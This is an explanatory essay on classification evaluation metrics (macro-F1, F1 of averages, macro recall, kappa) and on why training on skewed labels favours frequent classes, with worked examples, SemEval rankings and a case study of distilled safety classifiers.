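The F1 of averages causes the most confusion because many papers call it macro-F1. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the F1 of averages is never lower than the average of the class F1 scores and that the gap can approach 0.5. If the number of classes K is odd, the limit is slightly lower, at 0.5 − 1/(2K²), or 0.48 for five classes.

The gap arises because macro-F1 combines each class's precision with the recall of the same class, whereas F1 of averages also combines it with the recalls of all the others. High precision on one class can then make up for low precision on another. Opitz and Burst give the exact size of the gap. With P for precision, R for recall and S for the sum of all the precisions and recalls, it is

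gap = 2/(K × S) × Σ (PₓRᵧ − PᵧRₓ)² / [(Pₓ + Rₓ)(Pᵧ + Rᵧ)]

where the sum runs once over every pair of classes x and y and leaves out classes whose precision and recall are both zero. Every term is a square divided by a positive number, so the gap can't be negative. A pair adds nothing if the ratio of precision to recall is the same in both classes, and it adds a lot if one class has high precision and low recall and the other the reverse.

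Model 1 has a gap of 0.061, and pairs that include class C account for more than 99% of it. C has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10, while A and B each have similar precision and recall. Macro-F1 includes C's F1 of 0.18. In the F1 of averages, C's perfect precision raises macro precision by 0.20, although the model misses 90% of C items.

Opitz and Burst also give an extreme two-class example in which a model gets 200 items right and 10,000 wrong, an error rate of 98%. If all the errors go in one direction, one class has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.01, and the other has the reverse. Mean precision and mean recall are then both about 0.505, so F1 of averages is also about 0.505, while macro-F1 is 0.020. If the errors are split evenly between the two directions, both scores are 0.020.

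Differences this large are rare among usable classifiers. In simulations where the model's errors were spread evenly over the other classes, Opitz and Burst found gaps of up to about two percentage points. Random guessing on two classes split 95% to 5% produced a typical gap of 13 points, and the two scores ranked the simulated results quite differently (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). Small gaps can also change a ranking. In one of their examples, shifting predictions towards one class raises F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers macro-F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

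In a 2023 competition at SemEval, an annual series of shared tasks in language processing, teams had to decide which of 20 human values, such as hedonism or humility, lay behind an argument. "Universalism: concern" applied to 47.6% of the arguments and "hedonism" to about 3.4%. *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Fang, Fang and Nguyen, 2023) describes choosing decision thresholds by macro-F1, computed as the average of the 20 F1 scores. The team didn't know that the organisers used "macro-F1" to mean the F1 of averages.

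They had trained four versions of BERT on definitions of the values. The definitions came either from the instructions given to the human annotators or from survey questions, and training either did or did not put extra weight on rare labels. On a second test set, 279 arguments from Islamic religious texts, the two scores support different conclusions about whether this helped:

| Model | Macro-F1 | F1 of averages (official) |
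|---|---|---|
| Organisers' BERT baseline | 0.216 | 0.28 |
| Annotators' instructions, unweighted | 0.252 | 0.28 |
| Annotators' instructions, weighted | 0.216 | 0.24 |
| Survey questions, unweighted | 0.254 | 0.28 |
| Survey questions, weighted | 0.231 | 0.26 |

On the religious texts, three of the four models beat the baseline in macro-F1, the best by 18%, but none beats it on the official score. This test set is small for 20 labels, so neither ranking is very secure. On the main test set, all four models beat the baseline on both scores, though the best model's lead is 0.059 in macro-F1 and only about 0.04 on the official score. Fang and colleagues discuss their results in terms of macro-F1, partly because Opitz and Burst recommend it whenever the aim is to give frequent and rare classes equal weight. Opitz and Burst ask authors to at least say which formula they use.

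### Five properties

In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz compares the scores by five properties that people seem to expect of a "macro" score:

1. Monotonicity: another correct answer never lowers the score, and another error never raises it.
2. Class sensitivity: the effect of an answer on the score can depend on the classes involved.
3. Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of one number per class.
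4. Prevalence invariance: the score stays the same if some classes become more or less common in the test set, provided that the model treats the items of each class as before.
5. Chance correction: the best score that guessing can achieve is known from the number of classes alone.

| Score | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Expected score of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
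| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | depends on the data |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1/K |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | 1/K |
| Macro-F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | at most 1/K |
| F1 of averages | yes | yes | no | no | 1/K |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | depends on the data |
| Cohen's kappa | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| MCC | no | yes | no | no | 0 |

Only macro recall has all five. The guessing baselines for macro precision and F1 of averages assume that the guesser uses every label at least occasionally. Always answering A in the example gives a macro precision of 0.14 instead of 0.20, because the other four precisions count as zero.

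Adding misclassified items to a test set can raise kappa. Suppose we add 100 D items, and the classifier that had always answered A labels all of them E. Its accuracy falls from 0.700 to 0.636, but its kappa rises from 0 to 0.136. The true labels and the predictions are both more varied, so the accuracy expected by chance falls even further, from 0.700 to 0.579. MCC, which was undefined, becomes 0.190, and macro-F1 stays at 0.165.

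Weighted F1 can rise for a different reason. Suppose a model correctly labels all ten items of one class, never uses that label elsewhere, and gets the other 90 items in the test set wrong. Its weighted F1 is 0.100. If the test set gains an eleventh item of that class and the model mislabels it, the class's F1 falls to 0.95, but its weight grows enough to bring the total to 0.104. Both examples involve poor classifiers. Opitz's formula for the effect of one more error implies that the score can't rise in this way when weighted F1 is above 0.5.

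### Does macro-F1 "treat all classes equally"?

Papers usually justify macro-F1 by saying that it "treats all classes equally", or something similar. For example, *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), which evaluates language models that sort software requirements into types, uses this exact phrase on the grounds that macro-F1 is an unweighted average. The weights are equal, but Opitz reserves the phrase, in its strict sense, for prevalence invariance, which macro-F1 lacks because F1 depends on prevalence.

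With 100 E items in the test set instead of 10, Model 2's F1 on E rose from 0.48 to 0.77. If the model also labels 20% of the E items as A and 10% as C, as it did with the original ten, its overall scores change as follows:

| Score for Model 2 | 10 E items | 100 E items |
|---|---|---|
| Macro recall | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.685 | 0.732 |
| F1 of averages | 0.694 | 0.739 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.870 | 0.854 |
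| Accuracy | 0.864 | 0.850 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| MCC | 0.724 | 0.730 |

Macro-F1 rises by 0.047 although the model is the same. The gain comes entirely from E, while F1 for A and C falls slightly because the model mislabels more E items as A or C. Model 1's macro-F1 falls from 0.391 to 0.381 because all 90 new items become false positives for A.

A change in class prevalence can also reverse a ranking by macro-F1. Model 3, which overuses the label E, had a lower macro-F1 than Model 2 on the original test set, 0.631 against 0.685. With 100 E items, Model 3 is just ahead, at 0.734 against 0.732. Both rankings are correct, because false alarms for E lower precision more when E is rare, and macro-F1 reflects the test set's class mix. Model 3 has the higher macro recall on both test sets because macro recall doesn't include precision.

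The dependence on prevalence is far stronger for very rare classes. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a two-class test that finds 80% of the positives and correctly rejects 90% of the negatives. As the positives fall from half of the data to one in a thousand, precision drops from 0.889 to 0.008, which lowers the F1 of the positive class from 0.84 to 0.016. Macro recall stays at 0.85. Of the 22 scores the paper examines, 11 change with prevalence, including F1, kappa and MCC.

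Opitz's remedy is prevalence calibration, which rescales the confusion matrix to give every class the same number of items before computing the score. Calibrated accuracy equals macro recall, and calibrated weighted F1 equals calibrated macro-F1. In the example, calibrated macro-F1 is 0.272 for Model 1 and 0.760 for Model 2, however many E items the test set holds. But the score then applies to an imaginary data set in which E is as common as A, which makes false alarms for E look much less serious than they would in practice.

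If a class's recall stays the same in a new setting, its precision there is recall × prevalence / the class's share of the model's predictions. Running the model on unlabelled data gives that share. For class E in the enlarged test set, the precision is 0.70 × 100/82, or 0.85. Precision itself doesn't carry over to new data as recall does. The calculation fails if the items themselves change, as when photographs come from a different camera, because recall then changes too.

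### When macro recall is the better choice

Macro recall is the probability of a right answer on an item drawn at random from a class drawn at random. *Balanced Accuracy* argues for it in the specific case of "judges", models that grade other models' answers. Developers use judges to compare how often each model breaks a rule.

Suppose a model breaks the rule in a share x of its answers. The judge catches some of these violations and wrongly flags some of the acceptable answers, so the share it reports is

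reported share = (recall on violations) × x + (false alarm rate) × (1 − x)

When a judge estimates the share of each model's outputs that are positive, the difference it reports between two models is the true difference multiplied by (recall − false alarm rate). With two classes, this factor equals 2 × macro recall − 1, so the judge with the highest macro recall shrinks real differences the least.

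In one of the paper's cases, 83 of 1,000 answers were violations. Judge A found 76% of them and cleared 85% of the acceptable answers, while Judge B found 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher macro-F1, 0.71 to 0.68, but A has the higher macro recall, 0.81 to 0.75. A is better for comparing two models because it preserves 61% of a real difference between them, while B preserves only 49%. A is worse for someone who has to act on each flag, since only 32% of its flags are right, compared with 41% of B's.

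The paper also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by macro recall found the judge that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false alarm rate at random from between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were no better than guessing, and the percentages may not carry over to a choice among good ones. The paper warns that macro recall can be unstable when there are many classes, because the rare ones have few items and those may be badly labelled. This matters for long-tailed label sets, and it applies to macro-F1 too.

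### Thirty-seven systems, ranked several ways

To see how much the choice of score matters in practice, Opitz re-scored the systems that 37 teams had entered in a SemEval-2017 task. Each system had to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The official score was macro recall, by which two teams, DataStories and BB_twtr, shared first place. These are four of the five best-placed systems, on a scale of 0 to 100:

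| Score | DataStories | BB_twtr | LIA | NNEMBs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro recall (official) | 68.1 | 68.1 | 67.6 | 66.9 |
| Accuracy | 65.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Macro-F1 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| F1 of averages | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 66.1 |
| Weighted F1 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Cohen's kappa | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| MCC | 48.0 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 |

NNEMBs came fifth officially but had the best accuracy and weighted F1 and tied for the best macro-F1. DataStories, an official winner, scored lower than the other three on accuracy, macro-F1, weighted F1 and kappa. Differences in recall explain these results. BB_twtr found 87.8% of the negative tweets but only 51.4% of the neutral ones, which made up nearly half of the test set. NNEMBs had recalls between 64.0% and 69.8% on all three classes. Opitz suggests that NNEMBs may be the safer choice for someone who doesn't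 know what mix of tweets to expect.

Most of these margins are under two points, and a clearly better system would probably have come first on every score. But competitions are often this close, and an official ranking can have lasting effects. Opitz counted 555 citations for the DataStories paper, 271 for BB_twtr's and no more than 30 for any of the next six. BB_twtr equals or beats DataStories on every score in the table, and Opitz speculates that the order in which the two winners were listed caused the difference in citations.

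### How researchers justify their choice

The organisers of the tweet task were unusual in explaining why they chose macro recall. Opitz read 42 overview papers of SemEval classification tasks from the preceding five years. Macro-F1 was the most common score, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula, so in some cases a reader couldn't tell which "macro-F1" the organisers had used. Opitz judged that 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their score (probably a misprint for 11.9%, since the other categories leave five of the 42 papers). Another 14.3% gave a weak argument, such as that the labels were imbalanced, and 73.8% gave none or appealed to what was standard.

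One reader judged whether the arguments were sensible, and SemEval is only a small part of the field. The share with a formula is easier to check, and it is low given that adding a formula takes one line.

Opitz doesn't name a best score, and instead recommends four practices:

- State the score with its formula.
- Argue for the choice, starting from how the class mix in the test data compares with the mix expected in use.
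- Report more than one number, such as accuracy and macro recall. With few classes, authors can list every class's recall, and with many they can report how much the class scores vary around a macro average.
- Allow several winners if no single score has a strong case. If there has to be one winner, rank the systems by the average of several well-chosen scores.

Averaging several scores is the weakest of these recommendations, because the choice of scores determines how much weight each kind of error gets. For example, macro-F1, F1 of averages and macro recall all depend on recall on the rare classes, so averaging them counts it three times in slightly different ways. Listing the scores separately avoids this.

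## Why training on skewed labels favours frequent classes

Model 1 in the worked example missed 94 tail items and labelled 75 of them as A. People often say that such a model has "overfitted the frequent classes". The phrase can mean three different things:

- Following the label frequencies. The model has learned that A is common, so it answers A when the evidence for another class is weak.
- Learning features that serve the head. A neural network turns each item into a list of numbers, its features, before choosing a label. Features that separate the frequent classes well may separate the rare ones badly.
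- Memorising the tail. The model fits its few tail examples by their accidental details, so it doesn't recognise new ones.

Overfitting usually means fitting the training data better than new data. Memorising the tail is the only case that meets this definition, and there the model overfits the rare classes, not the frequent ones. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues make a broader distinction between bias towards head classes and a shortage of tail examples.

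### Following the label frequencies

Bayes' rule gives the odds between two classes once the evidence is in: the ratio of their prevalences, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is under one class than under the other. In the worked example, A has a prevalence of 0.70 and E of 0.01. Suppose an item's features are 20 times likelier under E than under A. Then

odds of E against A = (0.01 / 0.70) × 20 = 0.29 to 1

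A is still three and a half times as likely as E, so A is the best guess unless some other class is more likely.

Counting items gives the same result. If 20% of E items and 1% of A items look like this one, a test set of 1,000 holds two such E items and seven such A items. Labelling all nine as A gets seven right, compared with two for E. E becomes the better answer only when such items are more than 70 times as common among E items as among A items. The threshold is about 23 times for D and about 12 times for C.

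Scoring by macro recall reverses the decision. Labelling the nine items E instead of A raises E's recall by 20 points and lowers A's by one, so macro recall rises by 3.8 points. De Alvis and Seneviratne give the general rule for maximising macro recall, which is to choose the class under which the item's features are most likely, regardless of how common each class is.

This effect can be large even for a classifier with no defects. Suppose the only evidence is one measurement, which is normally distributed in both classes with the same spread, and the mean of E is two standard deviations above the mean of A. With 700 A items and ten E items, the most accurate rule is to answer E only when the measurement is more than 3.12 standard deviations above the mean of A, which finds 13% of E items. If the two classes were equally common, the best cut-off would be one standard deviation above the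 mean of A and would find 84%. Using that lower cut-off on the skewed data would find about eight of the ten E items but would mislabel 111 of the 700 A items as E.

Developers usually train neural networks with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones in the training data, which depend on the label frequencies. A model that learns its task perfectly therefore starts with odds of 70 to 1 in favour of A over E, before it takes the input into account. Maximising accuracy requires much of this neglect of rare classes, but a user with another goal can adjust the model's probabilities to correct for the label frequencies.

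### How frequent classes shape the network

Real training adds faults of its own. It changes the network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the reverse of the gradient. The last layer holds one vector of weights per class. The network multiplies this vector by the item's feature vector h to get a score for the class, then converts the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, a single training item changes the vector of class k in proportion to

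- (1 − p) × h if the item belongs to class k,
- −p × h if it doesn't,

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to class k. Each item thus pulls the vector of its own class towards its features and pushes the other vectors away.

At the start of training, the model gives each of the five classes in the example a probability of about 0.2. Over 1,000 training items with the same class mix as the test set, the vector for A gets 700 pulls of strength 0.8 and 300 pushes of strength 0.2, so the pulls total 560 and the pushes 60. The vector for E gets 10 pulls and 990 pushes of the same strengths, which total 8 and 198. Items of different classes have similar features at this stage, so the pushes lower E's score even on E items. The updates to the earlier layers, which compute the features, are also sums over items, and 700 of the 1,000 terms come from A.

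In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 30 two-class data sets and recorded the accuracy on each class after every epoch, or pass through the training data. The networks labelled at least 99% of the majority training items correctly within three epochs. On most of the data sets, training accuracy on the minority class fell to 0% in the early epochs and rose only later. On three balanced data sets, the networks learned both classes at the same pace.

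The delay depended on more than imbalance. One data set had 110 majority items for each minority item, but its classes were so well separated that the network learned both equally fast. Another had a ratio of 111 but about 1,290 minority items. The network learned its minority class more slowly, but that class never fell to 0%. The absolute number of rare examples therefore seems to matter as well as the ratio. Some of the data sets are very small. One has only seven minority items, so its test recall depends on one or two of them.

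Theoretical results support this. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) proves that, under strong imbalance, training on all the data at first follows nearly the same path as training on the majority alone, and only later enters a small region where the minority features improve. When a network learns each class also depends on the training algorithm. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) notes that some algorithms that rescale the gradient treat minority classes markedly differently, but does not explain why. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) shows in a simplified network that giving rare examples more weight changes when the network learns their features.

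Classes with more training images also end up with longer vectors (larger norms), as *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) found after ordinary training on ImageNet-LT. A likely reason is that training keeps pulling a frequent class's vector in a consistent direction, while it pulls a rare class's vector only a few times and pushes against it less once the model gives that class a low probability.

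Length matters because a class's score is the length of its vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose two class vectors are at right angles and one is twice as long as the other. An item whose feature vector lies between them is assigned to the class with the longer vector if the angle to that vector is less than about 63 degrees. Long vectors are one way for the last layer to encode label frequencies, but they don't explain the whole gap between head and tail accuracy. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, fixed all class vectors at the same length. With ordinary cross-entropy training, accuracy on ImageNet-LT was still 68.8% for the head and 22.4% for the tail.

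### Minority collapse

When the skew is extreme, the vectors of the rare classes can merge into one. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, using a simplified network that keeps the last layer and replaces everything below it with features that training can place anywhere, subject to a limit on the average size of the features and of the class vectors. If all classes are equally large, the best solution spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible, with equal angles between them. With some large classes and some small ones, the angles between the small classes' vectors shrink as the imbalance ratio rises, and are zero past a certain ratio. The model then gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the item.

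Training on skewed labels favours frequent classes because they supply nearly all of the average loss. Since size is limited, the solution with the lowest loss uses the available size to keep those classes apart.

Fang, He and colleagues then looked for the effect in real networks by cutting the number of training images in three, five or seven of the ten classes in CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST. Once the ratio of frequent-class to rare-class images was large enough, the angles between the rare classes' vectors fell to zero. In another experiment, they gave each rare class five or six training images and varied only the size of the frequent classes. Test performance on the rare classes was worse at a ratio of 1,000, so adding data for frequent classes can harm performance on rare ones.

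Their proof covered only the limit of an infinite ratio, and they found the finite threshold numerically. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) credits Hong and Ling (2024) with the exact threshold and reports a similar collapse in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place items of the same class close together. The threshold applies to data with exactly two class sizes, so it doesn't predict at what point the classes of ImageNet-LT, which come in many sizes, would merge.

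### Memorising the tail

A network whose rare classes have merged cannot fit even the training items from those classes, but most large networks eventually fit their rare-class training items. In experiments by Mustapha and colleagues, training accuracy reached 100% on both classes, but recall on new items stayed much lower for the minority class than for the majority class, especially at high imbalance ratios.

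Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why overfitting affects the rare class more. They study a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space by the widest possible margin.

1. If the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of training items, the classifier can usually separate the training items perfectly, because it can adapt its direction to their individual quirks.
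2. On new items, the scores of each class follow a normal distribution. Training items follow the same distribution, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin now sits exactly on it.
3. The total amount of such shifting has a limit, which both classes share. Shifting most of a small class uses up little of it, so the classifier puts the boundary close to the rare class.
4. New items get no shift. Many of those from the rare class therefore land on the wrong side.

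In a simulation with 4,000 dimensions and 10,000 items, 15% of them in the minority class, more than half of the minority's training scores had moved to the margin. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers trained on gene-activity measurements and on features that pretrained networks had computed from photographs and film reviews. They also show that giving the two classes different margins moves the boundary without changing its direction. This can even out their errors, but if the classes differ too little for the amount of data, no position of the boundary does much better than guessing.

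The theory takes the features as fixed. In a full network, training also moves the features of each training item towards the vector of its class. If a class has a thousand images, the network has to do this using something most of them share. If it has five, the network can use whatever those five happen to have in common, and the features of a new image without it end up away from the class vector. De Alvis and Seneviratne describe experiments by Ye and colleagues in which the training and test features of tail classes drifted apart in this way. The larger the drift, the lower the test images scored for their true class.

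The background of a photograph is an obvious candidate for such an accidental detail. *OFBD* (2026) attributes failure on tail classes to background bias as well as scarce data. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) argues that misleading cues are easy to learn when a class has few examples, because they are then unusually consistent. It adds that researchers have barely studied this problem in long-tailed data.

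### Telling the causes apart

Three measurements help identify the cause: which classes the model assigns misclassified tail items to, how training and test accuracy compare in each class, and the effect of refitting only the last layer. The table shows what the accounts above predict for each measurement.

| Cause | Where missed tail items go | Training accuracy on the tail | Refitting the last layer on balanced data |
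|---|---|---|---|
| Following the label frequencies | Similar but more frequent classes | Low if the network has not memorised its examples | Tail rises, head falls somewhat |
| Features that serve the head | Often other rare classes, if their features have merged | Low if the classes have merged | Little gain |
| Memorising the tail | Whichever class is nearest, often a frequent one | High | Little gain on new items |

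The direction of the confusions is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for a bias toward frequent classes. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) tests classifiers on photographs of North American wildlife. On a test set designed to reduce bias, accuracy on horses, a rare class, was close to 0%. The network mostly classified them as red deer or domestic cows when the whole body wasn't visible. Label frequency may not fully explain this apparent preference for frequent classes, because it persisted in the best model that used corrections for the long tail. The paper also attributes the errors to camera views that were missing from the training images. An unfamiliar picture can be assigned to a frequent class because frequent classes occupy more of the feature space. Confusion among rare classes is more informative, since label frequencies alone rarely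 explain it.

Comparing training and test accuracy is a more direct check for memorisation. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the worst class under several training methods. The datasets were ImageNet-LT and CIFAR100-LT, a skewed selection of small images in 100 classes.

| Training method | ImageNet-LT, training | ImageNet-LT, test | CIFAR100-LT, training | CIFAR100-LT, test |
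|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced loss | 84.59% | 0% | 80.00% | 0% |
| Balanced Softmax | 91.81% | 6% | 90.91% | 5% |
| LOS | 93.72% | 10% | 91.23% | 8% |
| CAR | 94.24% | 18% | 92.73% | 14% |
| CAR with ConCutMix | 94.85% | 22% | 93.17% | 18% |

Class-balanced loss gives rare classes more weight, and LOS refits the last layer with softened labels. Zhu and colleagues propose CAR, which adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the confusion between classes, with extra weight on mistakes about rare ones. ConCutMix creates extra training images.

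Every method fitted the worst class well in training, so these classes had not merged completely. Nearly all of that accuracy disappeared on new images, even with methods that compensate for class frequency. This is strong evidence of memorisation, although it doesn't rule out a remaining preference for frequent labels on new images. CAR raised worst-class test accuracy from 10% to 18% while training accuracy barely changed, so the gain came from better generalisation. However, its accuracy on the ImageNet-LT head was 67.0%, against 70.8% for LOS.

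The worst-class figure exaggerates how bad a typical tail class is. The ImageNet-LT test set has only 50 images per class, so 18% recall means nine correct images, and the lowest of many noisy results will be low partly by chance. If all 136 tail classes had a true recall of 30%, the worst would still score around 13% on this test.

Refitting the last layer shows how much information the features already contain. Kang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way, then froze the backbone (every layer below the last) and trained a new last layer on batches drawn equally from every class. Terven and colleagues repeated this in 2026 with another network, and also tried it after training with Balanced Softmax. The table gives accuracy on a test set with the same number of examples from each class.

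| Training on ImageNet-LT | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, ordinary | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| The same, new last layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Terven and colleagues, ordinary | 68.8% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| The same, new last layer | 65.2% | 50.5% | 32.5% | 49.4% |
| Balanced Softmax | 63.6% | 51.4% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| The same, refitted last layer | 54.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 49.4% |

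In the 2019 experiment, changing only the last layer more than tripled accuracy on the tail, so the features must have held information about rare classes that the original last layer did not use. Retraining the whole network on balanced batches did worse, with 24.5% on the tail. The new last layer still left the tail 34.5 points behind the head, so Kang and colleagues went too far in concluding that imbalance "might not be an issue" for learning good features. Biased class scores can account for the part of the gap that closed, but scarce or memorised tail examples more likely explain much of the rest.

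The Balanced Softmax rows need more caution. Terven and colleagues found that refitting raised tail accuracy in all eight benchmark settings, and they take this as a sign that part of the remaining error lies in the last layer. But their refitting step compensates for label frequencies twice, by drawing equal numbers from each class and through the loss. This probably overcorrects, biasing the model towards the tail. On ImageNet-LT, tail accuracy rose by 6.9 points, but head accuracy fell by 9.1 and overall accuracy also fell. A rise in tail accuracy from refitting is therefore good evidence of usable features only if overall accuracy also rises, as it did when refitting followed ordinary training.

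## When a low macro-F1 has another cause

People who see a large gap between accuracy and macro-F1 often reason like this:

1. The labels are skewed, so a few classes supply most of the data.
2. Accuracy is high.
3. Macro-F1 is much lower.
4. Therefore the model has overfitted the frequent classes.

The first three statements imply that the failing classes must be mostly small, because a large class with low recall would pull accuracy down. But the fourth assumes that these classes fail because they are rare, and a rare class can fail for some other reason.

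Model 2 in the worked example meets all three premises, with an accuracy of 0.864 and a macro-F1 of 0.685. Yet it uses the labels C, D and E 132 times for 100 such items, so it doesn't favour the frequent labels. Even a model with the same recall on every class can have a macro-F1 well below its accuracy. If it found 87% of the items in each class and spread its mistakes evenly over the other four labels, its accuracy would be 0.87 and its macro-F1 about 0.69, because its precision would be lower on rarer classes.

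A rare class can also have a low F1 because it is hard to recognise, because people disagree about its label, or because the test set has too few of its items to give a stable score. These problems often occur together with a real bias towards frequent classes.

### Classes that are hard at any size

CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has the same number of training images in each of its ten classes, so frequency can't explain differences between them. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports an accuracy of 91.4% on automobiles and 62.5% on cats after ordinary training. The paper's training method, designed to even out accuracy across classes, narrows that gap from 28.9 to 20.5 points. If cats were a tail class, it would be easy to blame their rarity for the whole gap.

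Different networks tend to be weak on the same classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found very similar patterns of class accuracy across architectures and training settings, which suggests that the cause lies in the data. It conjectures that a weak class usually resembles another class, as cats resemble dogs. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024) found that hard examples cluster in certain classes even in balanced data sets, and that the number of hard examples in a class correlates above 0.9 with its error rate. This correlation is close to true by definition, but it confirms that difficulty is unevenly spread across classes.

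Larger label sets show the same spread. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives an optimistic estimate that image classifiers reached 100% accuracy on 121 of 1,000 classes and only 59% on the hardest. The hard classes included shiny or see-through objects ("hook", "water bottle"), a material ("velvet") and a scene type that varies widely ("restaurant").

### A safety classifier with seven categories

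A study of safety classifiers shows how hard it can be to tell difficulty from rarity. These classifiers decide whether a prompt to a language model breaks a safety policy. Current ones have billions of parameters and are slow without a graphics processor. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce the answers of a large teacher model. Their teacher was Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters.

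The teacher model sorted about 97,000 prompts from 24 public data sets into seven harm categories or "safe". The labels were skewed, with 67.9% of the prompts marked safe and only about 1,300 marked as self-harm, the rarest category. The researchers trained several kinds of student model on these labels, from a word-count model to a language model with half a billion parameters. To offset the skew, they gave extra weight to each category's positive examples when training most of the students. The weight was the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12.

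They then scored every model on test prompts that the teacher had not labelled, using a decision threshold of 0.5 throughout. The main test slice was roughly balanced, with 76 to 300 prompts per category and no safe prompts.

| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | Qwen2.5 student (0.5 billion) | DistilBERT student (66 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
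| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |
| Macro-F1 | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.500 |

The skew of the 97,000 prompts can't explain the teacher's macro-F1 of 0.556, because the teacher labelled those prompts and did not train on them. Rarity doesn't explain the order of the categories either, since self-harm had the fewest training prompts but is DistilBERT's second-best category. The teacher's macro-F1 is low because of three weak categories. The other four average 0.68.

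Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the problem to the category definitions, especially the one for harmful advice. On the full set of test prompts, both the 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-million-parameter network had an F1 of about 0.20 and a recall of about 0.14 for this category. The public standard behind the categories covers only specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, but the researchers had widened the definition to include any harm in the form of advice. Models usually labelled such prompts as safe, because the advice looked harmless on its own, or as illicit acts, because they detected the act being advised. The researchers propose returning to the narrower definition and moving advice on committing an act into the category of that act.

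The argument is plausible, but the uniform failure supports it less than the researchers suggest. The students learned from Llama Guard 3's labels, so they would copy its blind spots whether or not the category made sense. The only other large model tested was a smaller version of Llama Guard 3. The researchers also created the test labels by converting the categories of existing benchmarks into their own, without checking the result against human judgement. A faulty conversion would also make every model score poorly on the same categories.

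The study also contains clear evidence of frequency bias. When the researchers trained one small network without the extra weights, its macro-F1 fell from 0.422 to 0.251 and its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. This was a single run, but the drop is far larger than the sampling error. Without correction, training on skewed data would have seriously hurt performance, but the weak categories remained weak even after the correction.

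Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, found a similar spread in a text filter that the Singapore government uses. They removed training examples from the largest harm categories to make the six categories more equal in size. On a test of Singaporean English, F1 still ranged from 40.0 for violence to 77.2 for milder sexual content, on a scale of 0 to 100. They compared seven moderation systems and attributed the generally low category scores to the "intrinsic difficulty of fine-grained safety labels". However, their filter's F1 for violence was 21.6 on a second test set and 88.9 on a third that held only unsafe prompts. A category's score therefore also depends on the test prompts and on how each benchmark's labels translate into the filter's categories.

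### Labels that people disagree about

Sometimes no model could score well because the correct answer is unclear. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to collect 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Two researchers then independently judged whether all, some or none of the labels were right on each of 60 posts, which had 129 labels in total.

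The researchers agreed on 43 of the 60 posts (71.7%), but Cohen's kappa was only 0.309. That is partly because they judged most labels to be right, which makes agreement by chance likely. Another chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to this gave 0.645. Rowe and colleagues say the researchers disagreed because many posts are vague enough to allow several readings and the categories of harm have fluid boundaries.

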